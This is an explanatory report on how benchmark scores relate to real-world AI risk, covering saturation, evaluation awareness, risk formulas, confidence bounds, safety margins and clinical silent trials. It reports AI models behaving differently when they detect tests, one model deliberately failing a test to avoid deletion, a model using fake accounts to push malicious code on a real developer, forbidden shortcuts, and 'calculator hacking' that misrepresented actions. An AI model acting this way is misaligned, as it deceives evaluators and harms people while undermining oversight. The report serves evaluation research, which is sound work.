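Saturation was high or very high in 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Real progress or repeated tuning to a fixed test might explain it. Larger tests were less saturated, which partly follows from the saturation formula, since more questions mean less noise. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on secrecy, but the sample included only four private tests, too few to show much either way.

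Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when the test launched in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

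In between, the June update corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These changes cannot explain the rise. A score of 5 per cent on the original 48 problems means the early leader solved two or three. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the remaining 41, or 37 per cent.

The rise isn't evidence of gaming either. The comparison of seen and unseen problems gave no clear sign of contamination in GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems also read solutions by earlier models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one of them judged two solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended, while another was simply impressed. First Proof's reviewers graded whole written solutions to a separate set of research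 problems and found that GPT-6 Astra and a system built on it could solve most of them.

Mathematicians now need a harder test to compare the leading models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, within a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. There were no solutions to leak when the problems were chosen, but that will change as people and AI systems publish proofs.

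Saturation causes a different problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because a perfect score shows that a model can do everything in the test but not how much more it can do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100 per cent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

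Evaluation awareness is common in recent models, though testers measure it in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI's results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so a tester relying on what the model wrote would have badly underestimated its awareness.

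For newer models, Anthropic also examines internal activity. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the other safety results overstate the model's safety, understate it or are about right.

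A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 5 per cent when it doesn't, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests:

measured rate = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent

If the model treats real use as real, the rate there will be 5 per cent, nearly three times the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Awareness of being tested would not bias the estimate if the model behaved the same either way.

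Recent models differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent without it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

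*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise heed.

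A model's awareness of being tested can therefore bias its score either way, including by making dangerous abilities look weaker than they are. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion.

A model may also wrongly conclude that real people are part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

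XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of being tested. The same question applies to other good results. On a new OpenAI test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, the rate fell from 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The score alone doesn't show how much of that improvement will carry over to real use.

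### Making tests harder to tell from use

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers tried to suppress the awareness of being tested in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they dampened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that the ordinary test made the model look safer than it was, although dampening those features may have affected its behaviour in other ways.

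A more direct approach is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, has the new model continue recent conversations with identifying details removed. Because the requests came from actual users, they contain fewer signs of a test. But those users were talking to an older model, so the replay can't show how they would have responded to the new one.

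Outside researchers, who have no access to private conversations, can use public ones. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five of its models wrote new final replies, and OpenAI compared their failure rates with its estimates from real use. It warned that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not reveal the same failures.

Before release, a developer doesn't know how a model behaves outside a test, so it can't confirm that the test is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this also undermines indirect measures of awareness, such as reading a model's internal activity, because validating them requires data from deployment. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which will help it correct future tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes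 combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and sets out where each falls short.

Until then, a bad result is more informative than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Six models did worse in OpenAI's tests than in use, so the test's failure rate shouldn't be taken as the real one. That doesn't make the failures harmless.

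The rheumatology clinic has an easier job than these developers. Its test letters are real, and it can send them through the same software in the same form as live letters, so a model has little basis for distinguishing them. But the clinic has to keep paying rheumatologists to label new letters for each final test.

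## How can a benchmark score be turned into an estimate of risk?

The rheumatology clinic's new system missed 3 of the 25 emergencies in its test, or 12 per cent. To estimate how many patients such misses might harm, the clinic has to combine that figure with others that a benchmark score leaves out:

expected harms per year = letters per year × share that are emergencies × share of emergencies missed × chance that a miss causes harm

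Suppose the clinic receives 4,000 letters a year, 5 per cent are emergencies, and one missed emergency in ten causes lasting harm before anyone notices. With a miss rate of 12 per cent, the expected number of patients harmed is 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.1, or 2.4 a year. A clinic that receives five times as many letters would expect to harm 12 with the same software and the same score.

The first two terms describe exposure, meaning how often a situation arises in which a failure could do harm. The formula still omits severity, so it counts a patient going blind and a patient spending three more months in pain as one harm each. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that there is little guidance on how to use capability test results in a risk model.

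Even the number of failures, and therefore how models compare, depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each of several models to the same 90 prompts, then multiplied each model's failure rate by an expected number of queries. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 per cent of the time. Gemma produced almost none, but 14.1 per cent of its responses were labelled as failures to refuse.

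### What safety benchmarks measure

Few safety benchmarks supply the missing terms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and finds that 81 per cent test only known risks, using triggers fixed in advance, such as a set list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks. Five cover problems that researchers understand from other areas of machine learning but seldom treat as safety issues, such as distribution shift, and only two look for behaviour nobody has foreseen.

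Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks report a pass or fail rate as their main or only result. Only 36 grade harms by severity, and 14 of those cite earlier research, industry standards or usage policies to justify the grades. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. About a third of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. One author classified the benchmarks and another checked the results, and Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as indications of a trend.

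The clinic's formula needs a pass or fail rate for one kind of failure. Averaging a benchmark's rates for copyright, harassment and chemical weapons is a problem because no single figure for exposure or severity fits all three.

### Adding exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to add exposure to a refusal benchmark:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Risk can be estimated by multiplying the share of harmful requests in a given category that the model doesn't refuse by the category's prevalence, which is its share of all real requests. The product estimates how often the model answers a harmful request of that kind, per request of any kind. One example takes refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, from the benchmark AIR 2024, and prevalence from the public conversations in WildChat.

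| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The last two rows differ from the main table in the paper, which contains an error. That table lists an estimated frequency of 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, but the refusal rates beside them would give about 1.5 × 10⁻³ and 9.0 × 10⁻³. The paper's appendix shows that the main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but leaves their prevalences in place. A reader who relied on the main table would conclude that violent content was about ten times as common as sexual content, when the reverse is true.

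With the figures corrected, the refusal rates range only from 81 to 98 per cent, while the estimated frequencies differ about a thousandfold. A developer would start with sexual content to reduce the number of harmful answers, but might still start with self-harm to reduce the harm itself, because one answer that helps someone injure themselves could do more harm than a thousand explicit stories.

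The formula treats every response that isn't a refusal as harmful, and AIR 2024 counts only clear refusals, so an ambiguous response raises the estimate as much as a dangerous one. The prevalences come from people who used a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and they would differ for another service.

The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's requests in the same category. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* shows how far test results can be from failure rates in real use. It gives GPT-5.4's failure rates on "Challenging Prompts", which OpenAI chose because earlier models had misbehaved on them, and the rates OpenAI later measured in ChatGPT.

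| Kind of failure | Challenging prompts | Real use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The two columns have different denominators, since most real conversations have nothing to do with any of these subjects. The categories also rank differently in each column. Sexual content's failure rate was less than a third of harassment's in the test but nearly twice harassment's in use. Non-violent wrongdoing had no failures in the test but about 114 per million responses in use.

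Replaying recent conversations with a new model avoids the multiplication, because the requests already occur in roughly their natural proportions. OpenAI predicted failure rates this way, and across 60 comparisons the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, which is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, but they were more useful for failures whose frequency changed substantially.

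### Adding severity

To compare harms of different kinds, an analyst needs a common unit, and money is the most familiar one. Yu and colleagues estimate what a small chatbot service might pay each year because users trick its model into reproducing copyrighted material. Multiplying their figures one at a time gives:

| Step | Figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 1,000 users × 10 a day | 3,650,000 queries |
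| Share that are relevant jailbreaks | 1% | 36,500 attempts |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| Share of failures that lead to a claim | 0.2% | 0.44 claims |
| Cost of a claim | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

The paper rounds each figure to a whole or half power of ten and gets $10,000. It presents this result as an illustration of scale, which nobody should use for a real service.

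Only the 0.6 per cent comes from a benchmark. It is GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests when testers put them into jailbreak templates that people had used online. The number of queries is an assumption about the size of the service. The 1 per cent is the share of WildChat queries that contained any well-known jailbreak, used because there was no reliable figure for how many of those queries concerned copyright. If one in ten did, the estimate would fall to $1,400. The estimate could also be too low, since some users ask for a paywalled article without using a jailbreak.

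The 0.2 per cent figure is weaker still. It is the number of copyright lawsuits filed in US federal courts in a year (3,944) divided by a rough annual total of two million takedown notices, most of them about copyright. Neither number concerns chatbots, and both omit infringements that the copyright owner never discovers.

The cost of a claim, $31,591, is the average on a logarithmic scale of 202 awards made by US courts between 2011 and 2020. This kind of average gives little weight to the few very large awards, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread given in the paper implies an ordinary average about thirteen times as high. Using it would raise the yearly estimate to around $180,000, a larger change than any plausible improvement to the benchmark would make.

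The calculation is still useful because it shows what to find out next. A service that kept records of jailbreak attempts could replace the 1 per cent with its own figure in a few weeks, but the chance of a claim would remain a guess for much longer.

For some harms, there are no court records or user logs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a direct formula from capability to risk as preferable but has none, so it uses expert estimates instead. For each of several benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate the value of each term in a risk model, assuming an AI model that can do the task. Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the group, and then answers again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this approach with Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The resulting probabilities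 for a step in a cyberattack could serve as rough estimates for later models. The paper describes the work as a preliminary demonstration and suggests using more participants and more rounds of estimation. Such estimates record the experts' assumptions so that others can dispute them, but agreement among the experts doesn't establish that they are right.

### The same failure rate with a different burden

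A second example in the paper concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health. Yu and colleagues wrote scenarios for different problems, some of which the teenager mentions openly and others only indirectly, through role-play or over several messages. A language model then graded the replies for empathy and other therapeutic skills. To estimate exposure, they calculated:

monthly exposure = teenagers who use AI for mental-health advice × conversations per month × the product's share of users × prevalence of the problem

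For each scenario, they then multiplied severity by the shortfall in the reply's quality. They averaged these products across the scenarios and multiplied the average by exposure. The result, called a "burden", is a score for comparing products, not a count of teenagers harmed.

In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. A benchmark that reported only this rate would rank them as equals, but GPT-5.6-Sol's estimated burden was about fourteen times as high. The main reason is that Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a 59 per cent share of users and Claude 3 per cent. (A third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, appears with a 10 per cent share, which doesn't fit the other figures printed for it.)

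The difference in users alone would make GPT-5.6-Sol's total burden about twenty times Claude Sonnet 5's. It was only fourteen times as high, so Claude Sonnet 5's burden per conversation must have been about 1.4 times GPT-5.6-Sol's, even though the two had the same rate of inadequate replies. A pass or fail rate can't show this because it counts a reply that just misses the standard the same as a terrible one. A public-health official deciding which company to approach first would look at the total burden, but a parent choosing between the two products should look at the burden per conversation, which was higher for Claude Sonnet 5.

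The ratio between the products is more reliable than the totals. The number of teenagers who use AI for this purpose, 5.4 million, is estimated from a survey, but the number of conversations each has per month is an assumption. Doubling it would double both totals and leave the ratio unchanged. Errors in the product shares would change the ratio, though, and teenagers in distress may not choose chatbots in the same proportions as other users. The grading is also imprecise, as the grading model matched an expert's labels 77 per cent of the time in a check of 30 replies.

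### When a test finds no failures

A developer who sees no failures in a thousand trials of a dangerous request can't conclude that the risk is zero, because that many trials could easily miss a rare failure. Yet multiplying the observed failure rate of zero by exposure and severity gives a risk of zero, however large they are.

How rare it must be follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is usually taken as the one that would produce such a result 5 per cent of the time:

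(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, it gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
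|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. The rule also shows that the test was too small to confirm that a system met the clinic's requirement. Even if the system had caught all 25 emergencies, it could still have been missing about one in nine. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system catches at least 95 per cent of emergencies, the clinic would need 59 emergency letters and no misses.

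Estimating risk from a benchmark score assumes that the trials resemble real use. Sending a system a thousand polite requests for a poison recipe shows little about how it will respond to someone posing as a toxicologist. The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt are not.

A developer can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused it. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew, so they could fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to a larger number of queries.

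Forecasts based on 900 queries estimated the risk from the most dangerous query among 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is a wide margin, but such a forecast is more informative than a result of zero. Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a chemical weapon recipe, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent.

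Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't cover real users who ask different things. A fit to only ten points also depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

### Failures that nobody looked for

These methods all require someone to have identified the failure in advance. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it wasn't tracking a habit the model had developed, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A refusal benchmark could not have detected this, and no estimate of exposure or severity would have included it.

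In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI replayed earlier conversations with GPT-5.1, then ran an automated audit for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The audit found calculator hacking, so it would have revealed the problem if run before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

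A similar rule to the rule of three applies to this kind of audit. OpenAI's audit for GPT-5.4 found no new misbehaviour in about 700,000 sampled responses from real use. OpenAI assumed that the audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. Under that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new types, the result could rule out only new misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000.

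The worst failures may be far rarer than that. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about a hundred such failures. OpenAI suggests deliberately sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, but this wouldn't reveal a danger from a new ability that no older conversation required.

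### Right once or right every time

Some tasks need the right answer every time, and a single-try score can hide how often a model falls short of that. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. They ran each question six times and calculated two main figures: the chance that a model is right on a single try, and the chance that it is right on all sixteen tries if it gets four at each variant in a family.

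The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but they got all sixteen right for only 86 per cent of families on average. The gap was larger for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91 per cent of the time on a single try but got all sixteen right for 63 per cent of families.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these figures don't apply to easy questions in general. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had answered its original question correctly. Individual people still scored 91 per cent after this filtering, and nobody measured whether they would get all sixteen right.

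Requiring sixteen successes in a row lowers the score. If GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had made its mistakes at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would have given it a perfect record on about 70 per cent of the families. Its actual figure was 92 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

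Whether a system's mistakes are random or consistent matters for risk because the two kinds need different remedies. Suppose two systems each missort 2 per cent of the clinic's letters, one at random and the other always failing on the same letters. Both make the same number of errors in a year. If the clinic runs every letter three times and takes the majority answer, the first system's error rate falls to about 0.1 per cent, while the second's stays at 2 per cent. The second system may also expose one group of patients to nearly all the danger, for example if the letters it misreads all describe the same unusual symptom.

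### Safety margins

Yu and colleagues recommend that developers multiply the failure rate measured on a benchmark by a safety margin, to allow for untested situations, changes in use and unstable behaviour. A margin of five would turn a measured rate of 0.2 per cent into a planning figure of 1 per cent. Engineers use a similar margin when they can't predict a bridge's load exactly, building it to carry several times the load they expect.

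According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to quantify a safety margin before release. The margin must allow for gaps in a model's evaluations and the possibility that someone will get round its safeguards.

It is hard to choose the size of the margin. Yu and colleagues suggest basing it on how much risk a field tolerates or on expert judgement. A developer with a record of past forecasts can do better by checking how wrong they were. OpenAI's predictions were generally within a factor of two to five, so a fivefold margin would have covered most of its underestimates. It would not have covered calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and then measured at 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI traces most of its largest errors to differences between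 its test set-up and the real service. It has since fixed some of these differences, so the right margin may shrink as the method improves.

Multiplying a measured failure rate of zero by a margin still gives zero, so the developer should apply the margin to the upper limit from the rule of three instead. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that limit is 0.3 per cent, and a margin of five gives a planning figure of 1.5 per cent. The limit allows for the small number of trials, and the margin allows for the differences between the trials and real use.

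Multiplying also assumes that the test understates the risk. Yu and colleagues treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, but tests made of unusually hard cases can overstate that risk. GPT-5.4 failed on 21 per cent of the challenging harassment prompts and in 0.06 per cent of real responses. Multiplying a result like that by five would exaggerate the risk further and could lead a developer to spend money on the wrong problem.

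A safety margin that suits one kind of failure may be far too small for another. AI developers also have less evidence for setting a margin than bridge builders, who can learn from centuries of collapses and measure the strength of their materials. AI developers' records cover only a few years, and their products change every few months.

### Certifying a failure rate

A stricter approach is to set a maximum failure rate and require statistical proof that a system stays below it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose doing this in two stages, modelled on aircraft certification. A public authority first sets the maximum failure rate and defines the conditions the certificate will cover. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on how often it fails under those conditions. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the maximum.

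Their worked example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They divide the possible causes of failure into glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and combine them with a formula that includes exposure:

total failure rate ≈ sum of (how often each condition occurs × failure rate under that condition)

To estimate each failure rate, the developer makes many slightly altered copies of pictures that the system classifies correctly, for example by adding simulated glare. For each copy, the developer records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these confidence values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The developer then averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling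 error. This method requires the system's confidence scores but no access to its internal workings.

The method's most fragile assumption is the normal distribution. Levy and Perl report that it often fails for language models when the alterations are random typing errors, and the certificate then loses its formal guarantee. They suggest redefining the conditions until the assumption holds, but the certificate might then cover situations chosen because they fit the assumption instead of the ones that users meet. The sample also has to be representative, and it might miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The method deals with random variation, so it doesn't protect against someone deliberately looking for an image that fools the system.

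The procedure starts with pictures that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures whether those classifications stay correct. A system that failed to see a fifth of all pedestrians, even in perfect light, could still score very well on the rest. A separate test would have to measure those misses.

The proposed limit for the car is one failure in a billion hours of operation, the figure that aviation uses for its most critical functions. The averaging step relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of pictures needed for a chosen margin of error. At 99 per cent confidence:

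pictures needed = ln(100) ÷ (2 × margin²)

A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 pictures, which a car maker could easily collect, but a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a million pictures a second would need more than 70,000 years to process them. The limit is also a rate per hour, while the test gives a probability per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the limit per picture might have to be far stricter still.

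The evidence for the method's accuracy also does not extend to such rare events. In one comparison with an exact count, its estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for most purposes, but it is more than a million times as large as a probability of one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and say that full validation would require certifying a real deployed system.

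The method is more realistic for limits of around one failure in a hundred, in a system whose inputs vary in ways its makers can describe. Its first stage would be useful even without the second, because someone would have to state publicly how many failures are acceptable before seeing how many the system produces. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet done this for high-risk AI.

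## Which decisions can a benchmark support, and what other evidence is needed?

In the rheumatology clinic's tests, the new system sorted 92 per cent of 500 letters correctly and caught 22 of 25 emergencies. Those results are almost enough for some decisions, but others need much more evidence. The table ranks five decisions, starting with the one that requires the least from the test.

| Decision | What the test has to get right |
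|---|---|
| Rejecting a candidate | The failure is real and would matter in use |
| Catching a regression | The score falls when the system gets worse |
| Choosing between similar candidates | The better system on the test is also better in use |
| Declaring performance under stated conditions | The error rate itself, on cases like those in the test |
| Approving release | The error rate in use, how often the failure could do harm, and how bad the harm would be |

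Even a crude test can justify rejecting a candidate. If a system marks a textbook letter about giant cell arteritis as "Routine", the clinic can drop it without knowing its exact error rate. Regressions between versions of a system are nearly as easy to catch, because the clinic tests both versions on the same letters and a mislabelled letter usually affects their scores alike. Choosing between candidates is riskier when their scores are close or they have different strengths.

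The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. A declaration of performance gives an error rate, which means little without the conditions under which it was measured. The clinic could truthfully declare an accuracy of 92 per cent, with an interval of 89.6 to 94.4, on last year's typed letters in English. Another hospital could rely on that figure only if its own letters were similar. Approving release also requires estimates of exposure and severity, which a score does not include.

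### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A system can pass or fail a small test by luck. The clinic requires a system to catch 95 per cent of emergencies, which means at least 24 in a test of 25. A system whose true rate is only 88 per cent will pass about 18 per cent of such tests. One whose true rate is 95 per cent will miss two or more emergencies, and so fail, in about 36 per cent of them.

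In this example, the test is twice as likely to fail the good system as to pass the bad one, but failing the good one does much less harm. The clinic would only keep its old system for a few more months, whereas a patient may go blind if it accepts the bad system. It therefore makes sense to let a failed test stop the release and to ask for more evidence after a pass. The argument is weaker if the old system is also dangerous, because the delay then puts patients at risk.

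The failure also has to be real. Most of the failures that Ansari and colleagues checked on three physics benchmarks were not, so someone at the clinic should read the three missed letters before rejecting the system.

When a benchmark tests for a dangerous ability, a model's failure is reassuring. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the parts of a program that contain planted security flaws. A model that can't exploit a flaw even with this help is unlikely to break into real software. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because the model might still fail without the help, but it is a reason to run a harder test.

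The same reasoning applies to the clinic. Both tests are easier than the real task, so failing them is more informative than passing. Failure would be less informative on a test harder than ordinary use, such as OpenAI's set of challenging prompts.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on such tests. The models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tasks.

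### Evidence beyond the benchmark

No single further study supplies everything that a release decision needs.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on local data | The site's own patients, machines and paperwork | Faults in the live data feed |
| Silent trial | New cases arriving through the live system | How people respond to the output |
| Randomised trial | The effect on people, compared with existing practice | Very rare harms, other sites, later versions |
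| Staged release | Experience of real use while few people are exposed | Failures too rare to appear in a small group |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Changes over time and failures nobody tested for | How to prevent the first harm |
| Safety case | An argument that connects the evidence to the decision | Whatever the evidence itself doesn't cover |

In a silent trial, the system runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data.

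From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and more often had an obstructed right kidney, so the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUC rose only to 0.51.

The file format caused most of the problem. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84 without retraining. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.92. An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed the fault, because all its images came from the original collection.

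Silent running can also expose a badly chosen test population. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical records, gives the example of developers who exclude patients using facts that emerge only after the prediction. A live system can't exclude those patients because it doesn't have the facts yet.

A silent trial takes months and requires someone to find out what happened to each patient. The way these trials are run also varies widely, and there are no clear guidelines, according to a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

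Randomised trials show whether using the system changes what happens to people, but they remain rare. HealthDay (2026) reported a study of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA, in which 2.5 per cent were linked to registered prospective trials and only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found positive primary results in 70 of 86 trials. That share may overstate how well AI works in general if hospitals mostly test promising systems or if successful trials are more likely to be published.

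A staged release limits the harm from whatever the earlier tests missed, but it also limits what the organisation can learn. The clinic receives about 200 emergency letters a year. If it started with a quarter of its letters, the system would process about 50 emergencies in the first year. The clinic would need 59 emergencies with no misses to show a catch rate of at least 95 per cent, and collecting them would take more than 14 months. In the meantime, a doctor would have to read every letter to protect patients and to find any emergencies the system had missed.

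Monitoring has to continue after the full release, and it needs correct answers to check the system's output against. An emergency in the "Routine" queue may go unnoticed for months, so the clinic should have doctors reread a random sample of routine letters. Incident reports can reveal other failures that nobody thought to sample for, if staff recognise and report them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

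Human checking can also weaken over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated good experiences can make people rely on a system more than its record justifies, and that rare failures may not correct this. They recommend that safety cases include measurements over time under realistic working conditions. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

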